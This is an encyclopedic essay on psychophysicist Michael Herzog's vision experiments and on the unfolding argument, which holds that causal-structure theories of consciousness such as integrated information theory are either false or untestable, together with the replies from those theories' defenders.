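# Michael H. Herzog and the unfolding argument against causal-structure theories of consciousness

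## Herzog's research on vision and the theories he criticises

Michael H. Herzog (born 1964) is a German psychophysicist who measures how visual stimuli affect what people see. Since 2004 he has been a professor at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), where he heads the Laboratory of Psychophysics. In GESDA's *Michael Herzog*, a short autobiographical note for a Geneva science foundation, he lists a diploma in mathematics (1992), a master's degree in philosophy on intentionality and representation (1993) and a doctorate in biology on perceptual learning. In 1998–1999 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Christof Koch at Caltech, where he studied how vision combines features over time. Koch later became a prominent supporter of integrated information theory (IIT), one of the theories Herzog criticises. Most of the publications listed in EPFL's *Prof. Michael Herzog*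 concern vision and its disorders, and only a small share concern consciousness. Among the latter is the unfolding argument, which he published in 2019 with Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Kathryn Hess. According to this argument, theories that tie consciousness to a system's wiring are either false or untestable.

### What an experiment on consciousness measures

To study consciousness in the laboratory, a researcher needs two situations that differ in whether the observer is conscious of something and in as little else as possible. Masking is one way to create them. The experimenter flashes a target, such as a small arrow, and a fraction of a second later flashes another shape, the mask. At the right delay, observers see only the mask. In metacontrast masking, the mask appears beside the target without covering it. Otto (2008), in *Grouping based feature attribution in metacontrast masking*,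 reports that a single line typically disappears if two flanking lines follow it after about 50 ms, but people see it clearly if the flanking lines appear at the same time or more than 150 ms later.

The hidden target still affects behaviour. When the mask is also an arrow and observers must press a button to indicate its direction, they respond faster if the hidden arrow pointed the same way. Their brains must therefore have registered the hidden arrow's direction.

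Binocular rivalry produces a similar contrast without any change in the stimulus. One eye gets a picture of a cat and the other a picture of a house. The observer sees the cat for a few seconds, then the house, then the cat again. People can even learn features of a picture that remains suppressed from awareness throughout the experiment.

*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) makes this contrast a requirement for theories of consciousness. Any phenomenon that a theory cites in its support should have an "unconscious alternative", a case in which the brain processes the stimulus but the observer is not aware of it. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a brain process goes with consciousness or with something that merely accompanies it. People cannot make this comparison by introspection, because they are not aware of their own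 unconscious processing. The data therefore always consist of something the observer does, such as pressing a button or choosing between two answers, and the unfolding argument relies heavily on that fact.

### Three theories of what makes the difference

Theories of consciousness differ on what distinguishes the brain of someone who sees the arrow from the brain of someone who misses it. Two of the relevant theories explain the difference by the type of network involved. In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output without returning to an earlier unit. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's output can later affect that same unit. Almost all of the visual cortex is recurrent, because areas that send signals onward also get signals back.

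The Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory (RPT) starts from this anatomy. According to RPT, a first sweep of signals through the visual areas extracts features unconsciously, and the stimulus becomes conscious when later areas feed signals back to earlier ones. The classic evidence comes from Lamme's recordings in monkeys in the 1990s. The animals looked at a textured square on a background of a different texture. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, initially responded alike whether their small patch of the image lay inside or outside the square. After roughly 100 ms, the response inside the square became stronger. Since each of these neurons responds directly to only a tiny patch, the extra activity presumably reflects signals from areas that cover more of the scene. Anaesthesia removed the late difference but left the early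 response intact, and later work found the difference missing when an awake monkey failed to notice the figure. This is good evidence that feedback accompanies seeing in monkeys, but it doesn't show whether the feedback matters in itself or because of what it accomplishes, which here is separating a figure from its background.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed IIT in 2004, starts instead with features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified and specific, and asks what a physical system must be like to account for them. He identifies consciousness with integrated information in the system's causal structure, which is measured by φ (phi). Roughly, one measures how strongly a system's current state constrains its own past and future, then cuts the influence of one part on another and measures how much of that constraint disappears. The value of φ is the loss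 at the cut that removes the least constraint.

φ is therefore zero for every purely feedforward system, however sophisticated its behaviour. Such a network can be divided into an earlier and a later group of units. The later group does not influence the earlier one, so cutting influence in that direction changes nothing.

Computing φ for a brain is infeasible because the number of possible cuts grows too quickly with the number of units. Supporters of IIT therefore cite proxies, the best known of which is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, researchers deliver a magnetic pulse to the cortex, record the electrical response across the scalp, and measure how hard that response is to compress. The index is high in waking and dreaming people and low in dreamless sleep, under many anaesthetics and in many unresponsive patients after a coma. These results are clinically impressive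 but weaker as support for IIT, because no proxy of this kind has a proven mathematical relation to φ, and a widespread and varied response in conscious brains is also compatible with other theories.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory (GWT), and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later gave it a neural form. The theory holds that a content is conscious when it is made available to many processes at once, so that the person can talk about it, remember it and plan with it. Much of the evidence comes from masking. In one experiment, Dehaene's group varied the delay between a digit and its mask. Invisible digits still produced early visual activity, but a late, widespread wave of activity, starting around 300 ms, rose steeply at about the delays at which people began to report the digit.

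Herzog's objections concern causal-structure theories, which hold that a system is conscious because its parts affect one another in the right pattern, whatever the system does as a whole. Recurrent processing theory (RPT) and integrated information theory (IIT) are both theories of this kind. Global workspace theory (GWT), by contrast, is normally a functionalist theory, which holds that a system is conscious because of the functions it carries out, however they are implemented.

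### Two stages and a delay

Herzog's own experiments address a different problem: when a percept becomes conscious. Koch had worked on it too. In *Is perception discrete or continuous?*, VanRullen and Koch (2003) thought that researchers had abandoned the idea that perception comes in separate episodes too quickly.

The colour phi illusion gives a reason to take the idea seriously. Two disks of different colours appear briefly, one after the other, in different places. People see a single disk that moves across and changes colour about halfway. But the visual system has no information about the second colour until the second disk appears, so it must construct the percept afterwards. Psychologists call an effect postdictive when a later stimulus changes how an earlier one looks.

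If the brain took snapshots like a camera, that would explain only some of this. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) point out in *Time Slices* that people can perceive apparent motion when two stimuli differ in timing by only 3 ms, which a camera sampling every 40 ms would miss. Yet two disks about 40 ms apart often look simultaneous.

Herzog and colleagues propose that vision has two stages, processing and perception. In the first, the visual system analyses features unconsciously, almost continuously and with fine temporal resolution. In the second, once the analysis is complete, all the features become conscious together. Duration is one of these features. When a green line lasts 50 ms, the percept contains the label "50 ms" just as it contains the label "green", but the experience does not itself last 50 ms. They compare this to a digital watch, in which a quartz crystal vibrates very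 fast while the display changes once a minute, although they do not think percepts arrive at regular intervals. A percept occurs when neural activity settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor state. They leave open how this yields consciousness. Reaching the attractor might trigger something like the broadcast in GWT, or the attractor states might themselves be the conscious states.

### The experiments behind the model

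Most of these experiments use a vernier, which consists of two vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower one shifted slightly to the left or right. If a left-shifted vernier appears for 30 ms and a right-shifted one follows in the same place for 30 ms, people see a single, nearly straight vernier, an effect called feature fusion. *Invisibility and interpretation* (Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen, 2014) reports that observers who knew about the set-up and had to say which of the two verniers was shifted to the right were correct about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

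Scharnowski et al. (2009), in *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, used fusion to find out how long the two traces stay separate. They first adjusted the second vernier for each observer until answers matched the first vernier half the time. Then they applied a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex at various delays. Pulses 20 to 120 ms after onset made the second vernier dominate the answers, while pulses between 120 and 420 ms made the first one dominate.

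If the brain had already merged the two offsets when the pulse arrived, the pulse could only have degraded the merged trace, and answers would have stayed at 50%. The answers shifted, so the brain still held two traces that the pulse could affect differently, up to about 420 ms after a stimulus that lasted 60 ms. *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color as revealed by visual masking* reports similar results with flashes of light instead of magnetic pulses, and for motion and colour as well as verniers.

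Herzog and colleagues describe a result that makes it unlikely that the visual system is just too slow to tell two 30 ms flashes apart. When the second frame contained a row of 25 verniers instead of one, observers could see the first vernier and judge it almost as well as when it appeared alone, although the stimulus at the centre of the screen was the same as before. The researchers propose that the 25 verniers group into one object, which leaves the first vernier as a separate object.

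In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) extended the method from one location to a moving stream. A central line appears, followed every 40 ms by a pair of flanking lines, each pair further out than the last. Observers see two streams moving apart. The later lines mask the central one, but if it has an offset, the whole stream looks offset, even though its other lines are straight. A second, opposite offset further along the stream cancels the first.

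In the first experiment, with ten observers, the opposite offset came 290, 450 or 570 ms after the central line. At 290 and 450 ms the two offsets cancelled, and answers matched the central line about half the time. At 570 ms observers reported the later offset. The experimenters then explained the set-up and asked observers to report only the central offset. At 290 ms nobody could do so. At 450 ms about half the observers could, so the often-quoted figure of 450 ms is an upper value that holds for some people.

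The later experiments bear more directly on discreteness. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues put opposite offsets at 330 and 490 ms, with no offset in the central line, and observers could report each of them separately. The same observers could not do so when the offsets came at 50 and 210 ms. The gap is 160 ms in both cases, but only the first pair straddles a boundary somewhere after 400 ms. In a further experiment with a longer stream, three offsets after the boundary merged with one another, as did three offsets before it, with little mixing between the two sets.

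A simple model reproduces the pattern. Each line in the stream has its own store of evidence *E*, which grows while the line is on the screen and leaks away at a rate set by a constant *τ*:

d*E*/d*t* = −*E*/*τ* + stimulus

The stimulus term is +1 for an offset in one direction, −1 for the other and 0 for a straight line. The store keeps its value when the line disappears. After 425 ms, the model adds up the values in all the stores and passes the total to a decision network. The researchers fitted the parameters by hand to the first experiment and kept them for the others. This fairly tests whether windows are sufficient to explain the data, but a model with windows built in cannot rule out other explanations.

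The samples are small, with eight to ten observers in each main analysis. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded two of eleven observers, whose answers showed no merging at 330 ms and something close to cancellation at 490 ms. Their stated reason is sensible, because the experiment assumed the opposite pattern as its starting point, but these two observers did not behave as the window account predicts.

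Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in *All in Good Time*, reviewed this and other long-lasting postdictive effects and concluded that they favour the two-stage model. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023), in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, found that the length of the integration window depends on how much there is to process, not on how strong the evidence is. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, inserted an unrelated object, such as a ring, into the middle of the stream and found that the offsets still merged. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie …*, decoded brain activity recorded from the scalp and found a distinct pattern at about 400 to 600 ms that accompanied the merged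 percept. The pattern also accompanied the observer's report, so this result alone cannot show whether it reflects the percept or the report.

### Does consciousness really wait?

In *The unconscious lag between reality and conscious perception*, the philosopher Matthias Michel (2020) describes a strange consequence of the model. A 100 mph fastball reaches the batter in about 375 ms, so if conscious perception lags by 400 ms, the batter would hit the ball before consciously seeing it leave the pitcher's hand. Herzog can accept this, since he holds that unconscious processing can guide fast action. A commenter on Michel's essay suggested instead that observers may see the first offset consciously, but that the later percept overwrites it before they can report it. Michel replied that observers in these experiments try to discriminate the first offset and fail, which is a stricter test than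 asking them to describe how the stream looks. But they still answer after the stream has ended, so a brief experience that left no trace would produce the same failure. The experiments firmly establish how long the offsets remain open to change, but concluding that nothing is conscious in the meantime requires a further inference.

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2018), in *In the interest of saving time*, object to the claim that experience is discrete. They think the data allow experience to be continuous, as it seems to be. Postdiction requires the brain to combine information over a stretch of time, but that stretch could be a sliding window that updates continuously. They also argue that a single brain state cannot represent a whole movement. If it did, either we would not really experience the disk in different places at different times, or our experience would change while the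 brain state stayed the same, which would violate the principle that experience depends on physical processes. If each perceived position instead had its own brain state, ten positions in one cycle of colour phi would require about 29 switches a second. Using recordings from a monkey's primary visual cortex, Fekete and colleagues estimated that the tissue could follow 2 switches a second as distinct steps, but that at 20 a second the steps blurred into smooth change.

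Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog replied in *Building perception block by block* (2019) that a window sliding over two successive disks would contain the first disk alone, then both, then the second alone. People should therefore see a still disk, a moving disk and another still disk, but they see only the moving one. Doerig and colleagues agree that different percepts need different brain states but deny that a percept *of* change needs a changing state. The steady output of a motion detector can encode direction and speed, so the switching speed of the visual cortex is irrelevant. They accept that on their view the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. This puts them close to illusionism, the position that the felt qualities of experience do not exist as the distinct things they seem to be.

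The reply is a good argument against a rigid sliding window, but a weaker one against the alternative that Fekete and colleagues favour, on which a percept is the whole unfolding course of brain activity and has no single moment of completion. The stream experiments, published later the same year, are stronger evidence, because a window that only slid along should treat two equal gaps of 160 ms alike. But they show boundaries in how the brain combines features, and someone could accept those boundaries and still hold that experience continues across them. The psychologist Peter White, quoted in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, doubted that anyone knows what evidence would demonstrate discrete frames. The debate continues in *Conscious vision*, where de Jong criticises a recent account of slow conscious vision for interpreting postdictive effects too discretely.

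The long delays also give some reason to doubt RPT. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use them to argue against theories on which adequate processing in sensory areas is enough for consciousness, and RPT in its usual form is one of these. Herzog accepts that the brain uses recurrent processing. According to *Time Slices*, vision is slow because an image on the retina fits infinitely many possible scenes, and the brain needs repeated, looping computation to settle on the most plausible one. He disagrees with RPT and IIT about whether the loops themselves make the result conscious.

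## How the small network and unfolding arguments work

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner had already questioned whether loops are enough for consciousness in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007). They looked for the smallest network that has each of the brain processes researchers had proposed as the basis of consciousness. In every case, a handful of neurons was enough. Few people would call such a small network conscious, so Herzog and his coauthors concluded that none of these processes is sufficient for consciousness by itself.

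### Two, seven and nine neurons

If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, two neurons that send signals to each other must be conscious. For theories based on synchronised firing, three neurons are enough. Stephen Grossberg's theory holds that conscious states are "resonant" states, which neurons and their inputs stabilise together. This requires seven neurons: three that compete, three that supply their input, and one that controls how closely the input has to match. For theories based on a loop of perception and action, a thermostat is enough, with one neuron to sense the temperature and one to switch the heater.

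Complexity is a harder case. In 1998, before IIT, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed to look for a cluster of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues meet this criterion with nine neurons in three groups of three, with weak links between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits, so it has 2^*p* possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 ms, on the second in 50 ms, on the third in 25 ms, and so on. The total time is

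100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 × (1 − 2^−*p*) ms,

which stays below 200 ms however large *p* is. With ten bits, the group settles on one of 1,024 states. The trick is that the complexity has moved from the network into the single neuron, which must hold as many distinct states as one likes and settle its tenth bit in about 0.2 ms. Real neurons can't do that. The example therefore works against the 1998 measure as a formula, but less well against the idea that consciousness needs a lot of complexity of a realistic kind.

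An obvious response is to add an ingredient. Herzog and colleagues go through several:

- Attention needs only one extra input from a second group of neurons, which can also be very small.
- Cognition doesn't help, because a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people and presumably isn't conscious.
- Size alone doesn't help either. Take a line of neurons in which each one connects only to its left and right neighbours. There is no obvious reason why 10 billion of them should be conscious if three are not.

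The last example shows that size alone is not sufficient, but size may still matter. A defender of one of these models could say that the mechanism is right but produces consciousness only in a large enough network. John Taylor, whose working-memory model was among those that Herzog and colleagues had reduced to seven neurons, wrote a commentary in the same journal issue. A blog post, *The Small Network Argument* (2009), quotes its opening, in which Taylor calls the criterion "interesting" and its result "disturbing", and says a model is suspect if it works with only 10 to 100 neurons or so. But anyone who answers that size matters has to explain how many neurons are enough and why, and nobody has done so. The recent review *Consciousness in the Brain* reports that current evidence establishes no threshold in neuron number, brain size or complexity.

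Herzog and colleagues accept that recurrence matters and call such features "trivially necessary". A neuron's membrane holds a signal only briefly, so if a stimulus becomes conscious several hundred milliseconds after it appears, recurrent loops have to sustain the signal until then.

### Accepting tiny conscious networks

The other response is to accept that the small networks are very slightly conscious. Herzog and colleagues object that this makes it hard to explain why a person has one consciousness. If two of these three-neuron networks are connected, do they merge, stay separate, or form new coalitions with a consciousness of their own? If any loop is enough for consciousness, a brain might contain as many consciousnesses as it has loops.

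IIT takes this way out. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out the third version of the theory, describe a light detector with two elements. One detects light, and the other remembers whether the detector was on and makes it more sensitive at the next step. They give this device a φ of 1 and therefore consider it conscious, with an experience they describe roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". IIT also answers the question about merging, with a rule that may seem arbitrary. Among overlapping sets of elements, only the one with the highest φ is conscious, so two connected networks become one consciousness if the whole has more φ than either part, and otherwise they stay two.

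If a theory accepts that tiny networks can be conscious, the small network argument has little left against it except the intuition that they aren't. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* reports Tononi's response that such intuitions are often wrong. It objects that IIT then redefines a word many other fields depend on. That is a fair complaint about usage, but it can't show that the theory is false.

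### The four premises of the unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, don't need anyone's intuitions about small networks. Their argument has four premises:

- **P1.** Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these rest on subjective reports.
- **P2.** For any recurrent system with a given input-output function, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
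- **P3.** No experiment that relies on a physical measurement can distinguish two systems with identical input-output functions, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
- **P4.** Researchers can't use brain activity as an indicator of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find.

A recurrent system could behave like a person in a masking experiment, pressing one button when the target is visible and another when it isn't. P2 implies that some feedforward network presses the same buttons on the same trials, and P3 implies that the two can be told apart only by looking inside. One has loops and the other doesn't, but under P4 this difference can't count as evidence about which one is conscious until something else has linked loops to consciousness. Under P1, only reports could establish that link, and the two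 systems give the same reports.

A causal-structure theorist must then either accept that the feedforward network can be conscious, which makes the theory false, or insist that it is unconscious. The second option puts the theory outside science, because no experiment could support or refute the claim and the only reason to believe it is the theory itself. IIT's defenders mostly attack P3 and P4.

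Doerig and colleagues define input broadly. When an experimenter stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse, as Scharnowski did to separate the two verniers, the pulse is part of the input. They also note that the problem gets worse when several causal-structure theories compete. RPT and IIT differ on which systems are conscious, as do different versions of φ, but reports can't be used to decide between them if systems with different structures give the same reports. David Chalmers and others have suggested a more modest approach, which is to look for lawful correlations between reports and brain properties without first explaining consciousness. Doerig and colleagues reject this approach for causal structure for the same reason, though they allow that it may work for other properties of the brain.

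### How to remove a loop

P2 is the mathematical part. Doerig and colleagues cite a theorem that Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. Let *F* be a continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a feedforward network *N* with finitely many units such that

|*F*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x* in the range.

A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous curve, given enough units. Roughly, each unit's response rises from low to high at some point along the input. The difference between two such steps at nearby points is a bump, and adding together enough bumps of the right heights traces the curve. Schäfer and Zimmermann proved a corresponding result for recurrent networks in 2006.

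These theorems guarantee that a matching network exists, to within a margin of error. For networks that run in discrete steps there is also a direct construction, which is exact. Consider a single unit that combines its own previous output *h* with a new input *x*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*(*t*−1) XOR *x*(*t*), with *h*(0) = 0.

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the unit computes 0 XOR 1 = 1, then 1 XOR 0 = 1, then 1 XOR 1 = 0, which is its final output.

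To unfold it, use a separate gate for each step:

*g*₁ = 0 XOR *x*₁, *g*₂ = *g*₁ XOR *x*₂, *g*₃ = *g*₂ XOR *x*₃.

The three gates output 1, 1 and 0 for the same inputs. Their outputs match the recurrent unit's on all eight possible sequences of three inputs, but no signal returns to an earlier gate.

The unfolded network needs one gate per input, so a million inputs need a million gates, while the recurrent unit handles them all. No chain of fixed length works for sequences of every length, because the answer depends on every input since the start. This doesn't refute P2, because every experiment ends, but unfolding a brain would take an absurd number of units. Copying its 86 billion neurons once for each millisecond of a one-hour session would require about 3 × 10¹⁷.

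IIT's supporters had already made this construction. Oizumi and colleagues took a small recurrent system with φ above zero and built a feedforward network that matches it for at least four time steps, over 9⁴ = 6,561 possible inputs. The feedforward network stores past states by passing them along chains of elements, one element for each time step. It needs many more elements than the original, and some of its layers have to work faster to make up for the extra layers. Oizumi and colleagues call this network a "zombie" and conclude that behaviour can't establish whether a system is conscious. Both sides therefore accept P2 but draw opposite conclusions from it.

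Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, reach a similar result using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which lets one rebuild any finite automaton (a device with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them) as a cascade of simpler automata that influence one another in only one direction. The cascade removes the limit on the number of steps, but its parts may still remember their own last state, so it is feedforward in a looser sense than the chain of gates.

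Doerig and colleagues also offer a real-world example. One group trained a feedforward network to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, and another later matched this with a recurrent network. The feedforward network received the last four screens at once, while the recurrent one received one screen at a time and had to use its loops to retain information about earlier ones. This illustrates how a loop and a longer input can do the same job. Doerig and colleagues call the two systems "empirically identical", but similar scores don't make them so, since the networks could make different moves in the same position.

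### Does a loop guarantee φ above zero?

IIT's own papers don't support Doerig and colleagues' claim that φ is always above zero in recurrent systems. Oizumi and colleagues write that integration is "by no means the only requirement for consciousness", and even integration takes more than a loop somewhere in the system, because every part must have both causes and effects in the rest. If two recurrent groups are linked in only one direction, the two together have a φ of zero, though each may have some φ of its own. A single unit can't be conscious in this version of the theory because it can't be divided, so the XOR unit above is unconscious according to IIT even though it has a loop, as is the chain that replaces it. Hanson and Walker also describe feedback in IIT as necessary but not sufficient.

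The mistake does little to weaken the argument, which requires only that some recurrent systems have both φ above zero and a feedforward equivalent. Oizumi and colleagues provide an example. But adding a loop to a feedforward network does not always make it conscious by IIT's standards.

### Adding φ without changing the behaviour

In an appendix, Doerig and colleagues show how to do it properly. They start with a feedforward network that computes a function *F* and cut it at some layer. Call the part before the cut *f*α and the part after it *f*β, so that *F* = *f*β∘*f*α, which means "apply *f*α, then *f*β". At the cut they insert a recurrent device with high φ, which computes some function *g*, and after it a feedforward network that computes the inverse, *g*⁻¹. The result is

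*f*β ∘ *g*⁻¹ ∘ *g* ∘ *f*α = *f*β ∘ *f*α = *F*.

The device scrambles the signal and the next network unscrambles it. This works only if *g* never gives the same output for two different inputs, since otherwise the next network could not recover the original input. For example, if *g* turns two bits (*a*, *b*) into (*a* XOR *b*, *b*), applying *g* again gives back (*a*, *b*).

High-φ devices are easy to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that he asked Tononi whether simple networks of XOR gates would be conscious according to IIT. Tononi said yes, and added that even a plain square grid would be. A grid of *n* gates has a φ of about √*n*, so a million gates give about 1,000. For the inverse, Doerig and colleagues point to another of Aaronson's examples, which uses matrices known to be invertible. A large enough device can raise φ to any level without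 changing the network's behaviour. Someone could therefore build a system with the reports and reactions of a sleeping person and a higher φ than any waking brain.

A similar trick separates what a system reports from what it experiences. In IIT, the structure of the part with the highest φ determines the content of experience. So suppose a feedforward network takes part in a binocular rivalry experiment and reports seeing a cat. Insert a recurrent network whose structure corresponds, by IIT, to the smell of ham, and cancel its effect as before. The system still reports a cat, but according to IIT it is smelling ham. (Nobody has worked out which structure that would be.)

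IIT's defenders have a possible answer. By the 2014 rules, the inserted device is conscious but the whole network isn't, because the feedforward parts have only one-way links to the device. So perhaps nothing is misreporting its own experience, and the network contains a conscious part that doesn't influence the reports. I think this weakens the claim that *the system* smells ham, but an experimenter who trusted the reports would still be wrong about what is being experienced in the network, and further reports wouldn't reveal the error.

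### A feedforward hearing implant

Whole feedforward brains are hard to take seriously, so Doerig and colleagues also describe a smaller case. A surgeon replaces someone's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same spike trains (sequences of nerve impulses) as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music and scores the same on every hearing test. A causal-structure theorist must either accept that the patient still hears consciously, although the implant has no feedback loops, or hold that the patient's conscious hearing has changed in a way that neither the patient nor anyone else could ever notice.

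This assumes that the sound areas are separate enough to replace, which may be false. Doerig and colleagues reply that in that case one could unfold the whole brain. The XOR example also raises a practical difficulty, because an implant without loops has nowhere to keep old information. It could run for years only if its output depended on a limited stretch of recent sound.

### Why the argument spares global workspace theory

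Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories, such as GWT, from the argument. Neuroscientists usually describe the global workspace as a highly recurrent network, but a feedforward network can make information just as widely available. In the example Doerig and colleagues sketch, two networks process different senses and pass the results to a workspace, which keeps them available by copying each layer to the next. Other networks can read the workspace at any layer. If a supporter of GWT insisted that the loops themselves are essential, the theory would become a causal-structure theory and the argument would apply to it.

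The exemption is less secure than they suggest. Their workspace network is only one of many feedforward equivalents. By the 1989 theorem, another network has the same input-output function, to within a tiny error, with a single layer between input and output. It has no workspace and nothing that looks like broadcasting. A supporter of GWT must either call it conscious, which gives up the theory, or call it unconscious even though it gives the same reports, which Doerig and colleagues don't allow supporters of IIT to do. Unfolding a network step by step may well preserve broadcasting, but P2 covers every network with the same input-output function, however it works inside. GWT is therefore not completely safe from the argument, and neither is any other theory that makes consciousness depend on more than the input-output function.

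The unfolded brain resembles the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Doerig and colleagues see two differences. The zombie argument is meant to refute every physical explanation of consciousness, while unfolding threatens only causal-structure theories. And one can reject the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible, but unfolded networks exist as a matter of mathematics. The argument takes the claim that these networks lack experience from IIT and RPT, not from the mathematics.

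### Why φ might still track consciousness in people

Measures inspired by IIT distinguish waking from dreamless sleep well, which needs explaining if φ has nothing to do with consciousness. Doerig and colleagues attribute this to efficiency. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and recurrent networks usually need far fewer neurons than feedforward ones for the same task. High φ would then go with efficient processing, which in humans happens to go with being awake. On this view, the measures are useful in the clinic because high φ accompanies consciousness without being the same thing, as fever accompanies infection.

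This is plausible, but they offer no experiment that tests it against IIT's explanation, and by their own argument no experiment could decide in IIT's favour. Efficiency also doesn't always require loops. Doerig and colleagues mention image recognition as a task that feedforward networks do more efficiently. Hanson and Walker construct a system with φ above zero and a feedforward counterpart that has as many states and goes through them in the same way. The two differ only in which binary label stands for which state, so φ can't be measuring efficiency in that case.

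## Replies from IIT's defenders and the dispute over falsifiability

Most replies to the unfolding argument are about evidence, not mathematics. IIT's defenders object to P1 and P4, the premises that limit what counts as evidence. P1 bases the study of consciousness on reports, and P4 bars researchers from treating brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset. The defenders have little reason to deny that a feedforward network could give the same reports as a person, since their own papers contain small examples of such networks.

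A few critics do dispute P2. *Time consciousness* (2021) links the argument to the view of the argument's authors that perception is discrete, because an unfolded network takes an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one. This link is weaker than it looks, because copying a brain in steps of a millisecond or less would reproduce every button press about as precisely as an experimenter can time it, whether or not experience is continuous.

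### First-person experience as evidence

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) gave an early answer on behalf of IIT in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*. They want to move beyond functionalism and behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should deal only with stimuli and responses. They think a theory of consciousness should start from the experience each of us knows directly.

Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, including Tononi, argue in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021) that a report counts as evidence only because the person giving it has an experience to report. Treating reports as the standard therefore "puts the cart before the horse". They point out that some patients who can't respond in any way are probably conscious, because the expected areas of their cortex become active when someone asks them to imagine a scene. A well-equipped robot, on the other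 hand, could pass a neurological examination better than many conscious patients. The patients are a good reason not to equate consciousness with behaviour. But doctors trust these scans because healthy people show the same activity and can say what they were imagining, so the inference still depends on reports.

This is close to Herzog's own answer. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that science can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between the two, though they don't deny that people have experiences. They also reject the idea that experience can serve as "ground truth" before any data come in, because science consists in backing theories with data.

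Some experiments seem not to need reports. In binocular rivalry, for example, the eyes reflexively follow whichever moving pattern the person sees at that moment, so a researcher can track what she sees without asking her. Herzog and his coauthors replied to Tsuchiya that such eye movements are public measurements too. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, answer that sometimes no measurement is necessary. If an awake, attentive person looks at a clearly visible, unmasked picture, we can infer that she sees it because we know that we would. That seems right, but it helps least where theories disagree. Masking experiments are informative because the same stimulus is sometimes seen and sometimes missed, and nobody can tell which happened by imagining themselves in the observer's place. Usher and colleagues grant that we learn little from the clearly visible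 case about how consciousness relates to the brain.

### Does IIT make consciousness idle?

Herzog and colleagues also argue that first-person experience can't support IIT even if one accepts it as evidence. They describe a robot that, according to IIT, always smells coffee, whatever it reports, much like the network that reports a cat while it smells ham. If IIT is true, we might all be like this robot and unable to say so. But IIT derives its axioms from what people find when they examine their own experience. If reports about experience can differ so completely from experience, nobody has a reason to trust the reports on which the axioms are based.

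Matthias Michel thinks the unfolding argument could have gone further. In *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)* (2021), he points out that believing something and being certain of it are functions too, so an unfolded network can have beliefs and be certain of them. Unfolded-Tononi is a feedforward being with all of Tononi's beliefs. He is absolutely certain that his own experience exists, develops IIT on that basis, then examines his brain and discovers that, by his own theory, he has never been conscious. Michel also imagines a machine that randomly either unfolds your brain or does nothing. Either way, you come out equally sure that you are conscious. He concludes that, if IIT is true, you can't know immediately and with absolute certainty that you are conscious, although IIT's first axiom says that you can.

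One could reply that a waking person knows she is awake even though a dreamer may be just as convinced. Similarly, someone with a recurrent brain might know she is conscious even though her unfolded copy is wrong about itself. This reply defends ordinary knowledge of one's own experience, but not the absolute certainty that IIT starts from.

The charge that consciousness has no causal power in IIT is too strong as a general claim. A watchmaker can replace a spring with a battery, but that doesn't mean the spring never moved the hands. Likewise, the loops in a person's brain can cause her reports even if a feedforward network could have produced the same ones. The coffee robot is different, because the wiring that determines its experience has no influence on what it says. So IIT allows systems whose reports carry no information about their experience, and the question is whether human brains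 are among them.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) gives a reason to think that evolution might make φ and intelligent behaviour go together in animals, although engineers could separate them. In computer simulations, small agents with evolving networks gained integrated information over the generations when their environment was complex enough and they faced biological constraints. This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on the same point about efficiency that Doerig and colleagues use to explain why φ is high in waking people without being consciousness. The simulations show only that φ rises with useful behaviour, which both sides expect.

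### Brain data without circularity

Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician and physicist who works on theories of consciousness, argued in 2020 that the premises of the unfolding argument would rule out almost all theories of consciousness, not only the causal-structure theories it targets. He attributed this to premise P4, without which the argument fails.

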